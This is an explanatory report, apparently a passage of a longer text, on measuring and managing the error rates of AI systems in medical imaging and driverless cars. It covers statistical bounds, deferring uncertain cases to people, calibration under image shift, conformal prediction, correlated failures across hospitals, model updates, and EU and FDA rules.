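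The bound can be weak even with thousands of images. If only 1% of the 3,000 images show a tumour, the system had only 30 chances to miss one, and its miss rate could still be almost 10%. The trials also have to be independent. If the images are ten similar views of each of 300 patients, the test may provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials, which would put the bound near 1%. The images also have to resemble those the system will process in use, because a test on clear photographs cannot bound the error rate on dark ones.

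Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the bound after one failure is roughly 4.7 / n.

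Estimating the death rate takes far longer than putting a limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate within 20% of the true rate would require data on about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. They conclude that test-driving alone cannot show that the cars are safe before they go on sale.

Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

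### Letting the system pass on doubtful cases

A user can often reduce harm without a better model by having the system pass doubtful cases to a person, which is called selective prediction. The system answers only if its confidence is above a threshold. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those cases.

Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 images: 5 among its 500 most confident answers, 15 among the next 300 and 80 among the last 200. The table shows what happens as the confidence threshold rises.

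| Coverage | Images answered | Errors | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 80% | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 1% |

Passing the 200 least certain images to people removes four-fifths of the machine's errors, but those images may be hard for people too. If people get 10% of them wrong, the total is 40 errors, 20 from the machine and 20 from people. If they get 40% wrong, the total is 100, as many as the machine made alone. Passing on a case can also do harm. In the Thai clinics, a patient with healthy eyes could face a long journey because their photograph was rejected.

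The best threshold depends on how much worse an error is than a human review. If an error causes a loss of k and a review a loss of r, the machine should answer without review when (1 − p) × k is less than r, where p is the probability that its answer is right. If an error is 20 times as bad as a review, the machine should answer only when p is above 95%. This assumes that reviewers are always right. If they sometimes make mistakes, the threshold should be somewhat lower.

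None of this works if the classifier's confidence is unrelated to its errors, because its risk would then stay at 10% however many images it declined to classify.

### Whether confidence falls when images change

Selective prediction would be especially valuable if systems became less confident whenever a new scanner or bad lighting made them less accurate, but recent experiments suggest that their confidence often falls too little.

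Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two small open-weight models on 100 food photographs, with four possible answers for each. The photographs were either clean or altered to imitate problems such as blur, compression and poor light. The more accurate model, Qwen2-VL-2B, got 99% of the clean photographs right. On the darkest versions, with brightness cut to 15% and some noise added, it got 22% right, about what guessing would give. Its average stated confidence was still 87%, about 3 points lower than on the clean photographs.

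Software can also read a model's internal confidence, which is the average probability the model gave to each piece of text in its answer. On most of the altered photographs, internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did. Under strong glare, the chance that a random right answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one was 0.91 for internal confidence and 0.69 for stated confidence. Many of the other comparisons are weaker evidence. On the clean photographs, for example, the model made only one mistake, so the figure depends on a single picture.

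In the darkest photographs, the model's internal confidence fell by only about 6 points and was hardly better than chance at identifying errors. Ferdous therefore recommends checking image quality before giving the picture to the model. This seems sensible, since a simple program can measure brightness without recognising any food. But such a check helps only with problems that somebody has anticipated.

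Adjusting the model's confidence afterwards didn't solve the problem. Ferdous fitted a correction on clean photographs, where the model was right more often than its confidence implied. The correction therefore raised the model's confidence, which greatly improved calibration in most conditions but increased the calibration error in the darkest photographs from 65 points to 76.

These were small models answering one kind of question. Ferdous also describes a 2025 study of three larger commercial models, GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, which found that they stayed overconfident as noise, blur or compression increased. Those models are now old, and current ones may do better. The portrait study found some improvement in the newest leading models, but it did not test how their confidence changes as image quality falls.

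Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, examined real changes instead of artificial damage. They trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks, including reading mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. They then compared ways of calibrating them, using images from the original source and from other sources, such as a different scanner or country.

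Calibration on the changed images consistently improved when the researchers started from a foundation model, a network already trained on a very large collection of images. It also consistently improved when they averaged the answers of three networks. For single networks, it helped to include a few irrelevant pictures, such as photographs of textures, when adjusting the confidence, so that the adjustment allowed for unfamiliar images. But these pictures often made calibration worse on images from the original source, and they tended not to help when the researchers averaged several networks.

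A hospital can therefore reduce overconfidence by choosing its methods carefully. But Roschewitz and colleagues measured average improvements over sets of images, and a better average doesn't guarantee good calibration on a particular scanner. Hospitals still need to check calibration on their own images, and again when the equipment changes.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lets a system give a set of possible answers instead of one, with a formal guarantee of how often the set will contain the right answer. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes the common "split" version, which works with any classifier. A hospital that wants sets containing the right answer at least 90% of the time could proceed as follows.

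1. Collect 99 images with known answers that the classifier did not learn from.
2. Give each image a score equal to 1 minus the probability the classifier assigned to the right answer. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new image, include every answer whose score would be 0.8 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 20%.

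If the classifier gives a new X-ray a probability of 70% for pneumonia, 25% for fluid and 5% for no disease, the set is "pneumonia or fluid". A set with several answers shows a doctor that the classification is uncertain, so the method can also help decide which cases to pass on.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the 99 old images and the new one are equally likely to arrive in any order. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it is among the lowest 90 with 90% probability. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated, though a poor one produces larger sets. But a new scanner breaks the assumption, because its images don't come from the same source as the 99 old ones.

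The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose that 95% of patients are healthy. A method's sets could contain the right answer for 94.7% of healthy patients and none of the ill ones and still reach 90% overall. In a ward where half the patients were ill, the sets would contain the right answer only about 47% of the time, even if the scanner and the classifier stayed the same. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that coverage fell below the guaranteed level when either the images or the mix of diseases changed.

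Coverage can fall a long way. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested programs that predict kidney disease from patient records rather than images. In a new population, the programs' sets contained the right answer for 22–25% of patients, against a target of 90%. For almost every patient, two of the programs gave a set with only one answer, which suggested certainty but was usually wrong. The COVID-19 study mentioned above, which also used records, found coverage of 84–100% in validation and 12–100% later.

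A hospital can use a fall in coverage as a warning that its patients or equipment have changed, but measuring coverage requires some new cases with known answers. If the hospital knows how the mix of diseases has changed, it can weight the old cases to match. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) recommends a similar correction for brain scanners, giving more weight to old scans that resemble those from the new site. It also recommends setting a separate threshold for each group of patients, because coverage can be good on average but poor in a small group. Weighting by resemblance works only if the new site's scans overlap with the old ones and the relationship between scans and answers is the same at both sites.

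### Why copies fail together

Hospitals that install the same program have copies of the same weights, so each copy will normally give the same answer for the same image. The correlation in the formula for joint misses is then 1, and using a second copy to check the first catches no further misses.

Suppose each of 100 hospitals has one patient with the same unusual form of cancer, and that any given reader has a 10% chance of missing it. If the hospitals use different readers whose errors are independent, they will miss about 10 cancers, and almost certainly between 2 and 20. If they all use the same program and the images are very similar, there is a 90% chance that they will miss none and a 10% chance that they will miss all 100. The expected number of misses is 10 in both cases, so the expected harm is the same. A health service might still prefer different readers, to avoid the 10% chance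 of missing every cancer.

Copies of a program won't always fail on the same cases, because images differ between hospitals. Human readers aren't fully independent, since they have similar training. But a program's strange error can recur wherever its cause does, whereas one radiologist's strange habit affects only that radiologist's patients. Once one hospital finds the cause of a shared failure, though, the maker can warn every hospital using the program and correct every copy.

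Programs from different companies may still make the same mistakes, because networks trained on similar images share many errors, and two products may even contain the same underlying model. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that many generative AI medical devices are built on other companies' foundation models, with little information about how those models were trained. A hospital that wants a second program to check the first should ask what each one is built on and test how often both fail on the same images.

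### Why an update needs new tests

Retraining a network can change its answers on images that the developers weren't trying to affect. Suppose an old version gets 9,500 of 10,000 test images right, and an update corrects 300 of its errors but introduces 200 new ones. Accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, but if the new errors are all on images from one type of scanner, the clinics that use it may be much worse off.

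An update also weakens the evidence from earlier use. In a mailing-list discussion quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), Lorenzo Strigini points out that RAND's calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Strictly, 275 million miles without a death are evidence only about the version that drove them. Ignoring all earlier evidence after a minor change would be excessive, but somebody has to check that the change was minor. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it.

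One inexpensive check is to run both versions on the same recent images and have experts review only the images on which they disagree. If the versions disagree on 2% of the images, their error rates on the full set can't differ by more than 2 percentage points, and the experts would have to review only 200 images out of 10,000. This check is good at finding new errors, but it misses errors that both versions make, and the sample may be too small to detect very rare ones.

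The hospital also has to know that an update has happened. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out that a supplier may change the underlying AI model after a device is on the market. The device's behaviour could then change even if its maker has altered nothing. Contracts should require notice of such changes, or let the hospital keep using the version it tested.

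### What regulators ask for

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires AI systems that the law classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions must state the level of accuracy and how the maker measured it. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and have protection against attacks, including adversarial examples where appropriate.

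The article sets no maximum error rate. This is understandable, because a tolerable rate for one task could be dangerous for another, but it means a lot depends on the meaning of "appropriate". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. A declared accuracy figure is also of limited use to a hospital unless the maker states which patients and equipment it covers.

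The National Law Review reports that an EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that most AI medical devices will count as high-risk because they need approval from an outside body. However, a proposed revision of the EU's medical device rules could limit how much of the Act applies to them.

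In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. Mondaq reports that the FDA asks makers to test their devices on data from sites that did not supply the training data, and to plan in advance how they will analyse subgroups of patients. The draft also mentions measures such as sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, and tests of repeatability, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. These requests are sensible given how shortcuts work, but the draft is not binding. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made finishing it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

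The FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a maker describe planned changes in advance, along with how it will test them and what effects it expects. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without applying again each time. Useful corrections can then reach hospitals sooner, but patients' safety depends heavily on how well the maker carries out the tests it promised.

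General models that answer in words are harder to regulate in this way, because nobody can test every question a user might ask. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on such devices, though the paper creates no new duties. Mondaq reports that it would grade risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be. The paper also discusses testing these devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, first assessing their knowledge and safe behaviour, then gathering evidence from real or realistic clinical work. The clinical stage matters because a model can do well on written medical questions without being able to read a scan, as the tests without images showed.
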